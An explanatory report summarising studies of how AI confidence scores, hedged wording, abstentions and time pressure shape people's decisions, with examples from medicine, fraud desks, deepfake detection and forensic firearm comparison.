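Hedged wording has had mixed effects. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's over-reliance on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging made users less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. These results are compatible, because a hedge can improve decisions if it appears mainly on wrong answers, but people may reject more right and wrong answers alike if it appears on both.

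### Percentages or words?

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, compared several ways of showing confidence. In it, 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high-confidence or low-confidence label, the same information in a more prominent speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording that suggested agreement or doubt, accompanied by source icons. Other groups saw only the source icons or no indicator.

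People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. Stated confidence therefore affected the ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect.

The format also made little difference. Percentages produced the lowest initial trust and simple labels the highest, but the gap was small, and the format had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. The experiment can't show which format leads to better decisions, because it measured only opinions. The researchers also assigned confidence without regard to whether the answer was correct, so it couldn't have helped people judge the answers.

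The team also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some thought confidence was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. An employee who read a fraud score of 87% this way might skip the call back to the customer.

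Words are ambiguous too, since people differ in what they take "very confident" to mean. In the Berlin experiments, the four-stage alarm showed a yellow light for "potentially" faulty containers, of which 18% were faulty, and an amber light for "probably" faulty ones, of which 50% were. Many people would expect "probably" to mean more than an even chance, but the students had practised with feedback and seen the real figures. A bank customer who sees "likely scam" once a year doesn't get that practice or those figures.

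### Overstated and understated confidence

People can rely too much on a system that overstates its confidence and too little on one that understates it. Overstated confidence can also damage trust later. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated their trust again after learning whether the chatbot had been right. On the five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Across right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by 0.57 points among participants who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence.

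The researchers suggest that chatbots should err on the side of stating too little confidence. That advice is less suitable for warnings, because a person who gets an understated "possible fraud" message may ignore a correct flag, and the resulting loss may outweigh any loss of trust.

People may also learn to correct a score that is regularly too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 participants. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The AI was right half the time, and each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants judge its answer.

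Some participants saw confidence scores centred around 50%, with higher scores for right answers. For others, the researchers shifted all the scores up (overconfidence) or down (underconfidence). For the last group, they reversed the scores, so that high confidence usually meant a wrong answer.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
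| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People in the overconfident condition accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, about the same as people with standard scores. The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

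The researchers described this learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to differences in its confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, they take the score at face value. If w is negative, they treat high confidence as a bad sign. After each answer, the model changes b and w in proportion to the person's surprise, the gap between v and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong).

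Participants began with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so when the AI reported 90% confidence, they expected it to be right about 89% of the time. With the learning rates estimated for the overconfident condition, one wrong answer at 90% confidence would lower that expectation to about 82% the next time the AI reported 90%. By the end of that condition, the average b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to almost 3, meaning that people trusted the AI less in general but paid more attention to differences between its scores.

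This suggests that a score can be useful without being perfectly calibrated, as long as higher scores still mean a higher chance of being right and people get feedback. However, the experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time, and participants learned the truth straight after each decision. As Li and Steyvers acknowledge, participants also had no independent way to judge the answers. Employees at a fraud desk get slower and patchier feedback, and most of the flags they see are false, so they would see few confirmed frauds from which to learn what a high score means.

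### Where grading helps and where it can do harm

Grading is most promising where people are busy, can't check, and would otherwise get a binary alarm that is usually wrong. It may also help more when the danger is less common. In a 2008 simulated flight study, graded alarms improved accuracy more when the chance of an engine malfunction was 10% than when it was 90%, though many real alarm systems monitor for dangers far rarer than 10%. The Berlin students could safely follow red lights that were right 88% of the time. But on the fraud desk with two thresholds, only 55% of calls above the upper one were fraudulent, so employees might not trust even the strongest flag as readily.

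Grading is unlikely to reduce errors by much where staff already have a well-chosen binary threshold or a quick, reliable check, though it may save them time. It could even increase losses if people treat a weak warning as an all-clear. Suppose fraud-desk employees check every flag from the single-threshold detector without making mistakes, at a cost of 2 per check, or 4,186 per 100,000 calls. If a second threshold leads them to check only the 110 strongest flags, they save almost 4,000 in checks but let 35 more frauds through. They come out slightly ahead at the earlier cost of 100 per missed fraud, but lose about 31,000 overall if each one costs 1,000.

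Graded warnings can mislead most when the grades are in the wrong order. On a phone line, for example, skilled fraudsters could degrade their audio until it scored lower than honest callers' voices. Employees would then spend their time on the strongest flags while more of the fraud was among the weak ones. Nearly half of the participants with reversed scores failed to learn a similar pattern, even though they found out the correct answer after every trial.

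## What do people do when the result is "inconclusive"?

When a detector gives no verdict, someone still has to decide whether to let the call continue, treat the patient or publish the video. Experiments suggest that people often decide differently than they would have without the detector, although engineers usually expect them to decide the same way. The word "inconclusive" is also little help to them, because it can mean at least four things.

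### Four meanings of "inconclusive"

A result may be inconclusive because the score is close to a threshold. The detector has then processed the case normally, and the result still contains information about the risk. On the fraud desk with two thresholds, for example, an inconclusive call had a 1.8% chance of being fraudulent, which was low but well above average.

A result may be inconclusive because the input is unsuitable, perhaps too noisy or too heavily compressed. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts who analyse suspected deepfakes. *TRIED*, by its researchers anlen and Wojciak, describes a video that appeared to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine, but was too poor in quality for detection tools to work. In another case, loud music covered possible traces of manipulation in a recording attributed to the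 president of Georgia. A cleaner copy might produce a verdict in cases like these.

A result may also be inconclusive because the material is outside the detector's scope. In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (2025), WITNESS technologist shirin anlen describes a leaked recording in which a former Cambodian prime minister allegedly ordered an assassination. Some tools couldn't analyse it because they didn't support Khmer. Tools also failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan because their training data contained no audio of that kind. Such a result isn't evidence about whether the recording is genuine, and a cleaner copy in the same language or format wouldn't help.

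Finally, several detectors may disagree. In Mexico, journalists put an original photograph and a manipulated version through public detectors, which gave conflicting results. One labelled the original as manipulated. How much people can infer from a conflict depends on how often each detector misses fakes and how often it flags genuine material. Suppose two detectors each flag 95% of fakes and 2% of genuine clips, and their errors are independent. If only one flags a clip, the odds that the clip is fake rise by a factor of about 2.4, because a false alarm (2%) is less likely than a miss (5%). A clip that had an even chance of being fake would now have a 71% chance. But detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so real results are harder to combine.

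### The neutrality assumption

Designers often estimate how well a system with an inconclusive band will perform before anyone uses it. They collect answers from people and from the classifier separately on the same cases, then use the classifier's answers where it would give a verdict and the people's answers everywhere else. This assumes that people who learn the classifier gave no verdict will decide exactly as they would without a classifier. Learning-to-defer methods make the same assumption when they predict an analyst's errors from decisions made without the system.

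Bondi and colleagues, whose software passed 1% of its wildlife photographs to people, tested how much the message shown with such photographs matters. They showed 198 online participants 80 photographs each and asked whether each contained an animal. All 80 came from the inconclusive band, though participants didn't know this. The researchers chose the photographs so that half contained an animal and the software's best guess was right half the time.

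Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The table shows how often participants were right. The figures in the last column are approximate because they are based on reported averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

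The notice alone improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated harder because they took it as a sign that the image was difficult. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't record how long people looked at the images.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images that the software had classified correctly but lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. The software tended to misclassify the images that people also found difficult. When the software was right, people often had the right answer already, so the prediction helped less. When it was wrong, they were close to guessing and easier to mislead.

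On these figures, showing the predictions would help only if more than about 63% of them were right. In the full test set, the software was right on 57.7% of the images it passed on, so hiding its predictions would still have been better.

The notice would barely change the whole system's accuracy. With 1% of images going to people, a gain of 3.5 points on those images adds 0.035 points overall. The effect would matter more on the fraud desk, where the inconclusive band contains over a third of all frauds.

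### Withheld predictions and missed treatments

The wildlife study didn't include a group that worked without AI. Even the photographs with no message appeared among others with AI messages. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) added that comparison in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, described in written cases based on real records. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, COPD (a chronic lung disease), any combination of these, or none of them. Each disease had its own treatment, so clinicians made three decisions for every patient.

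Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the patient probably had that disease. About half the clinicians saw every score. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them, but still saw the patient's other scores.

The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. This let them study the clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the abstention rule, though a real system couldn't do it. About one in ten of the withheld scores was correct, to imitate a rule that sometimes abstains unnecessarily. The results below cover only decisions where a score was likely to mislead.

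| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the disease but went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but missed treatments stayed as common as when clinicians saw the misleading scores. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not, so researchers who measured only accuracy might have concluded that abstention was neutral. For these patients, leaving a disease untreated may also do more harm than treating one they don't have.

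When the AI deferred, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have the condition. Before they could continue, they had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but confirming this once may not be enough to change a habit. People who work with alarms learn that when no alarm sounds, usually nothing is wrong, and they may read a missing score the same way.

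Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure, pneumonia may seem enough to explain the patient's condition. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly more difficult when scores were missing, so the message doesn't seem to have reassured them about the patient as a whole.

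Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the effect. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one in practice, but by 2 points among those who had. The researchers didn't test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have affected the later cases, although it wouldn't easily explain why only missed treatments stayed high when the scores were withheld.

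### Why the two studies differ

In the wildlife study, participants answered one question per photograph. When the software gave no prediction, the screen showed no other AI output that might suggest an answer. The clinicians had three questions per patient and saw AI scores for some of those questions, which could draw their attention away from the others.

The tasks also had different defaults. Participants had to rate every photograph on a scale from "definitely no animal" to "definitely animal", so they couldn't give an answer by doing nothing. A clinician who was unsure about heart failure could leave the treatment unselected. Doubt may therefore have led clinicians to leave the treatment unselected more often than to select it.

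Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Bondi's team compared overall accuracy, which could rise even if people missed more animals, as long as they reported fewer animals that weren't there. The team also doubted that its findings would carry over to other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

A fraud desk's work is more like the clinicians' task. An employee might see "known device", "number on file" and "voice check inconclusive" on the same screen, and the call continues unless the employee intervenes. Suppose the "inconclusive" message raised the miss rate of the fallible reviewers from the earlier example by the same 11 points, from 20% to 31%. They would let through about 11 of the 35 frauds in the inconclusive band instead of 7, and the best upper limit for the band would fall from 0.24 to about 0.18.

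Jabbour and colleagues propose formal training to remind clinicians that they still have to consider a disease when its score is missing. The software could also require clinicians to make an explicit decision about each missing result. The study tested neither remedy.

### Is no suggestion better than a doubtful one?

Even when an AI's abstention affects people's decisions, it can still be better than showing them a bad guess. The clinicians made more correct decisions when misleading scores were withheld than when they were shown, although they did best without AI. Whether to abstain or show a guess depends on how often the guesses would have been right.

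In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues asked people to decide whether short phrases by online shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as one about quality mattering more than brand. A fictitious AI system always labelled the clear phrases correctly. For the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct suggestions, another group wrong suggestions and a third group none. The analysis included 108 participants.

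People labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly with correct suggestions, 69% with no suggestion and 42% with wrong ones. Withholding a suggestion therefore lowered accuracy by 7 points if the suggestion would have been right and raised it by 27 points if it would have been wrong. If people reacted the same way to a system that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, showing its suggestions would improve accuracy only if more than about 79% of them were correct. In the wildlife study that threshold was 63%, so it varies with the task.

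Many participants didn't notice the influence. In the group with wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions hadn't affected their decisions, yet the group was far less accurate than the others. Asking staff is therefore a poor way to find out whether they ignore a detector's doubtful guesses.

### Does abstention damage trust?

Papenmeier's participants rated the abstaining system about as highly as the others, which is relevant to companies that may worry customers will lose confidence in a detector that often returns "inconclusive". Its average competence rating was 5.58 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.75 for each of the systems that always gave a suggestion. Its average trustworthiness rating was 5.72, compared with 5.78 for the correct system and 5.88 for the wrong one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

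The ratings are only weak evidence that abstention does no damage. Participants gave the same average competence rating to a system that was right on every phrase and one that was wrong on a third of them, so they apparently couldn't tell how good a system was. The abstaining system also abstained only on phrases that people found difficult. Users might be less forgiving if it gave no verdict on a case that looked easy.

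Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether an AI withholding advice affected how often people accepted its later advice. They analysed data from 455 people, who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Participants first chose an option, then saw the AI's response and could change their choice. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions. On the last two questions, the AI advised both groups to switch to a good option they hadn't chosen.

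Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had experienced abstentions accepted the later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. The other 340 people accepted it 68.1% of the time with abstentions and 73.4% without them. The drop in this larger group wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was.

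Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. On questions they had first answered wrongly, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those who experienced abstentions, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. This comparison rests on only 182 answers. People's initial accuracy didn't explain the pattern, which suggests that their belief in their own skill mattered more than their actual skill.

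Wolczynski and colleagues argue that abstention spared confident users the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less mental burden with abstentions (2.14 on a five-point scale) than without (2.64). But Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that this lower burden raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point gap unexplained.

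The experiment presented abstention favourably. Participants read beforehand that the AI would give advice when it was likely to be useful, but the software chose the two abstentions at random. An unexplained "inconclusive" might annoy the same people. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it couldn't make anyone's answer worse. If abstentions also led experienced employees to accept more advice from a fraud detector with many false alarms, they might follow more of its wrong flags as well as its right ones.

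### When AI answers replace "I don't know"

People can abstain too. A reviewer who can't tell whether a voice is real may ask a colleague or call the customer back, but only if they recognise that they don't know. A system that always offers an answer can make this less likely.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice wouldn't be a sensible way to get the right answer.

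In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined only 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect also appeared when people didn't have to seek advice. In a later experiment that showed the AI's answer automatically, they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

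Access to the AI made people more confident and less accurate. Across the experiments that measured accuracy without paying participants for correct answers, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

Financial incentives helped only a little. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining. A reminder appeared with every question. Participants without AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, and declined 41%, for an average loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and declined 8%, so they lost about 36 cents on average, when declining every question would have lost them nothing.

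These experiments show what can happen when AI advice is nearly always wrong. Some newer models answered most of the questions correctly, and with a reliable model it would often be sensible to accept the answer instead of saying "I don't know". The researchers didn't test an AI that sometimes abstained, so it is unclear whether its "inconclusive" would make people more willing to admit that they don't know. Still, the results give designers a reason to be careful about replacing "inconclusive" with a best guess, because a reviewer who would have asked for a second opinion might accept the guess instead.

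### "Unknown" soldiers and inconclusive cartridges

Armies faced a similar problem with combat identification systems, which are meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a signal to the target. If the target carries a working transponder, the device identifies it as a friend. Otherwise the device shows "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a fellow soldier whose transponder has failed.

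As with the inconclusive fraud calls, the meaning of an "unknown" label depends on the base rate. If a soldier meets 50 friends, 45 of them with working transponders, and 50 enemies, 91% of the people labeled "unknown" are enemies. If 40 of those 50 enemies were civilians instead, the share would fall to 18%.

In a 2009 experiment, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands had 24 people identify targets in a simulation, with and without such an aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants what it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves. An "inconclusive" label could therefore include a count, as a flag can. On the fraud desk, the label would say "about 2 in every 100 are fraudulent".

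A soldier who treats "unknown" as "enemy" and a clinician who treats a missing score as "no disease" both mistake an inconclusive result for a definite answer, but they err in opposite directions. Designers therefore can't assume that abstention will always make people more cautious, or always less.

Forensic examiners also use "inconclusive" as a formal finding. In a 2023 study, Max Guyll and colleagues asked 228 US firearms examiners to judge whether cartridge cases had come from the same gun. More than a fifth of the decisions were inconclusive. When examiners reached a conclusion, they were right over 99% of the time. With inconclusive findings included in the total, they matched 93.4% of pairs from the same gun but ruled out a match for only 63.5% of pairs from different guns.

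Inconclusive findings were about six times as common for pairs from different guns as for pairs from the same gun. If a pair had a 50% chance of coming from the same gun, an inconclusive finding would lower that chance to about 14%. Such a finding would favour the defendant, so jurors would be wrong to treat it as neutral or as a near-match.

The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that studies of forensic accuracy shouldn't automatically exclude inconclusive findings from the error rate. If studies exclude them, examiners can avoid errors by choosing "inconclusive" whenever a comparison is hard. A company can similarly make its deepfake detector look more accurate by widening the inconclusive band and publishing accuracy only for the remaining clips.

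### Journalists and conflicting detectors

Journalists often work with files that have been repeatedly copied across several social networks and messaging apps, so they can expect inconclusive results. Fact-checkers told WITNESS they found confidence scores hard to interpret, according to anlen and Wojciak. WITNESS's experts therefore explain what may have affected a result, such as background noise or a poor recording. This helps a journalist decide whether to look for a better copy or a different kind of evidence.

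When detectors disagree, adding another may not settle the matter. Pro-Russian accounts spread an image of a Ukrainian soldier who had lost several limbs and used it to link the Ukrainian army to Nazism. Detectors disagreed about whether AI had manipulated it. As anlen reports, investigators traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style and used other kinds of image analysis. In what appears to be the same case, *TRIED* reports that the team concluded the image was authentic.

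Better tools sometimes resolve a conflict. In the Mexican case, WITNESS's experts had access to more advanced detectors than the journalists did and concluded with high confidence that the suspect image had been manipulated. But specialists also have to check their tools' results. Analysts who examined a recording of Ghana's president before an election recognised that their detector had raised a false alarm.

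Journalists have less other evidence to check for audio than for photographs or video. They can search for earlier copies of a photograph or find out where a video was filmed, but a supposed private phone call may have no witnesses and no other recording. They then depend more heavily on the detector, even though noise and overlapping voices make an inconclusive result more likely.

Public figures can exploit the uncertainty. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. WITNESS's experts confirmed that it was genuine, and the footage showed a large crowd and a sign language interpreter from several camera angles. Anlen and Wojciak point out that it is harder to prove that a recording is unaltered than to find signs of manipulation. If detectors had returned "inconclusive", the candidate could have cited that as support for his claim.

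These cases show how much freedom editors have to choose which result to trust when detectors disagree. An editor who tries detectors until one confirms the story will usually find one, and the more tools the newsroom tries, the weaker that confirmation is as evidence. It would be safer to choose the tools before seeing any results and to record every answer, including the inconclusive ones. The cases come from an organisation that helps journalists with difficult material, so they don't show how often newsrooms face conflicting results or how often they then publish a mistake.

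## Do AI warnings improve decisions made under time pressure?

In an emergency, a warning can improve either the speed or the quality of people's decisions without improving the other. Researchers therefore have to measure three things separately: how closely people follow the system when they are rushed, how long they take, and whether they decide better than they would have in the same time without it. Laboratory experiments are most informative about the first, while the best evidence on the third comes from trials in hospitals and emergency call centres.

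### Do rushed people follow the system more?

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable when the share is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this share in 20 images, and again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit, shown by a countdown.

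The researchers calculated how much weight each expert gave to the AI. If I is the expert's first estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final one, then

weight = |F − I| ÷ (|F − I| + |F − A|).

An expert who first said 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 50% would have given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) give 0.49 and 0.55, but apparently from the same experts, so they don't add independent evidence.

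Part of the rise may be noise, because hurried experts may be less consistent and the formula counts any change of answer as a response to the AI, even a move away from its estimate. A regression that accounted for the direction of each change showed a similar rise, from 0.41 to 0.48, though inconsistent first estimates could inflate that figure too.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found a larger effect in a task where they controlled the AI's mistakes. They trained 47 people to predict from a student's background and habits whether the student would pass a course. Participants then saw each case with the AI's prediction and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases where a trained person had a fair chance of noticing. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions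 when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people solving spatial puzzles or estimating quantities were more likely to accept the AI's advice when they had more time to make their final decision. Shortening the time for looking at the problem beforehand had no consistent effect.

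The timing of the AI's answer could explain the difference. Rastogi's participants saw it at the start, while Cao's saw it after giving their own. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that time pressure strengthened anchoring in both experiments, so that people stayed close to whichever answer came first. When rushed, a fraud-desk employee who sees a flag as the phone rings may therefore stick with the flag, while one who sees it after talking to the caller for two minutes may stick with the impression that the caller is honest.

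### Advice before or after a first judgement

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders in one experiment. The 316 participants spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to fictional aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine earned a full point and the second-best earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so by itself it would have earned 70% of the possible points.

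Some participants saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed without penalty. In the table, over-reliance is how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no countdown | 66% | 86 | – |
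| No AI, countdown | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first, no countdown | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, countdown | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no countdown | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, countdown | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The countdown significantly increased over-reliance when participants saw the advice first. The increase was smaller when they had to answer before seeing it. But the advice also helped more under pressure, raising scores by 23 to 25 points with the countdown and by 11 to 13 without it, because people working alone did much worse when they hurried. People can still do better with the system than without it, even if they over-rely on it more.

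The advice saved little time. With the countdown, participants who saw the advice before answering took 41 seconds per puzzle, those who answered first took 55, and those without AI took 44. Whether the 14-second difference between the two orders matters depends on whether other cases are waiting. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points. Someone who answered first would finish about 22 and earn about 17, despite scoring slightly higher on each. Someone without AI would earn about 14. For a single urgent patient, 14 extra seconds may be acceptable if they lead to a better decision, although the difference in accuracy between the two orders was not statistically significant here.

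Rushing may also become a habit. In a first experiment with 159 people, Swaroop's team turned the countdowns on and off every five minutes. Over-reliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56% when the countdowns were on, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise was small partly because participants who had worked under a countdown kept working quickly after it disappeared. A comparison of busy and quiet hours at a fraud desk could understate the effect of pressure for the same reason.

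Another group in the larger experiment received advice on only some puzzles, which is closer to how warnings appear. When advice was shown first and there was no countdown, this group over-relied on it more than people who received advice on every puzzle. With a countdown, the difference disappeared.

Asking people to answer before seeing the AI's advice seemed to help mainly those who tended to follow bad advice. On hard puzzles with a countdown, this group scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when the advice came first. Other participants were about as accurate either way, but faster when the advice came first. The researchers explored this pattern after collecting the data. However, people who over-relied on the advice in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second, so software could in principle adapt to each user.

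In baggage screening, the order of the aid's verdict and the person's inspection made a clearer difference to accuracy. In a 2022 paper, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. When an automatic aid gave its verdict before the inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance about as much as it did for people without an aid. When the verdict came after the inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people without an aid. But participants with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

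### When extra time is worth having

Extra time helps people only if they can use it to find mistakes. In the student-prediction experiment, participants disagreed with the AI's unaltered predictions only about 10% of the time, no matter how much time they had. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a sign that participants knew no more than the AI about those cases.

They express the accuracy of a person and an AI together with a simple formula. If the AI is right with probability q, and the person follows right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability w, then for a yes-or-no decision

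accuracy = a × q + (1 − w) × (1 − q).

Suppose people follow correct advice 90% of the time, whether they have 10 seconds or 25. Suppose they also follow wrong advice as often as Rastogi's participants did on the reversed cases, which was 52% of the time with 10 seconds and 33% with 25. The extra 15 seconds would then raise their accuracy from 87.9% to 88.9% if the AI is right 95% of the time, and from 73.2% to 80.8% if it is right 60% of the time. These estimates are optimistic because the researchers chose AI mistakes that people could recognise.

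In a second experiment, Rastogi's team gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Overall accuracy was roughly the same as with the other ways of dividing the time. The policy did help people reject wrong low-confidence predictions, but only if they were also told how confident the AI was.

The check also has to fit within the deadline. Swaroop's AI gave a reason that participants could compare with the rules and symptoms on the screen, which may explain why they scored slightly higher than the AI alone even when they hurried. The students in the simulated chemical plant could look inside a container in about eight seconds. An employee who needs two minutes to call a customer back can't do so if the caller will send the money in 30 seconds. Listening for another ten seconds would add little, but a rule that delays the transfer would allow time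 for the call.

### Better estimates, better decisions?

The pathology experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. The improvement was larger under time pressure, as in the alien puzzles, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, because the experts always worked without the AI first and then saw the same images again with it.

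A more accurate estimate doesn't always lead to a better decision. One kind of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the decision to use it depends on whether the estimate reaches that threshold. Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 29 moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side after correct AI advice, and 38 moved from the right side to the wrong side after incorrect advice. Rosbach and colleagues use those 38 cases, about 7% of the estimates, as their measure of automation bias.

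Half of those 38 cases occurred with the countdown and half without, so pressure didn't make such reversals more common. It may have made them worse, since the average error was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without. But this is weak evidence, because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. The experts hardly noticed any effect of the pressure, as their average confidence with the AI was 3.63 out of 5 with the countdown and 3.65 without.

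Mastrianni's team tested decisions in a more realistic emergency. Thirty-five surgeons, doctors and other trauma providers watched 12 simulated cases of injured children while a recorded voice reported the findings. They had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other treatment. In some cases, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them. In others, the same display also showed risk estimates and recommendations at the end of the report. Three-quarters of the recommendations were correct.

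Compared with no AI, the full display multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Showing the findings alone multiplied them by 1.26, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that recommendations are better than well-organised information. Neither display made providers faster.

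Other results raise doubts about whether the recommendations caused the improvement. In about a third of the decisions for which the software had prepared a recommendation, the provider answered and moved on before it appeared. Final answers chosen before that point were right 64% of the time with the full display, compared with 56% without AI and 55% with the findings alone. Providers hadn't yet seen the recommendations, so the recommendations can't have caused this difference. Later corrections explain a little of it, because an answer that a provider changed no longer counted as an early one. Differences between the cases or chance may also have played a part.

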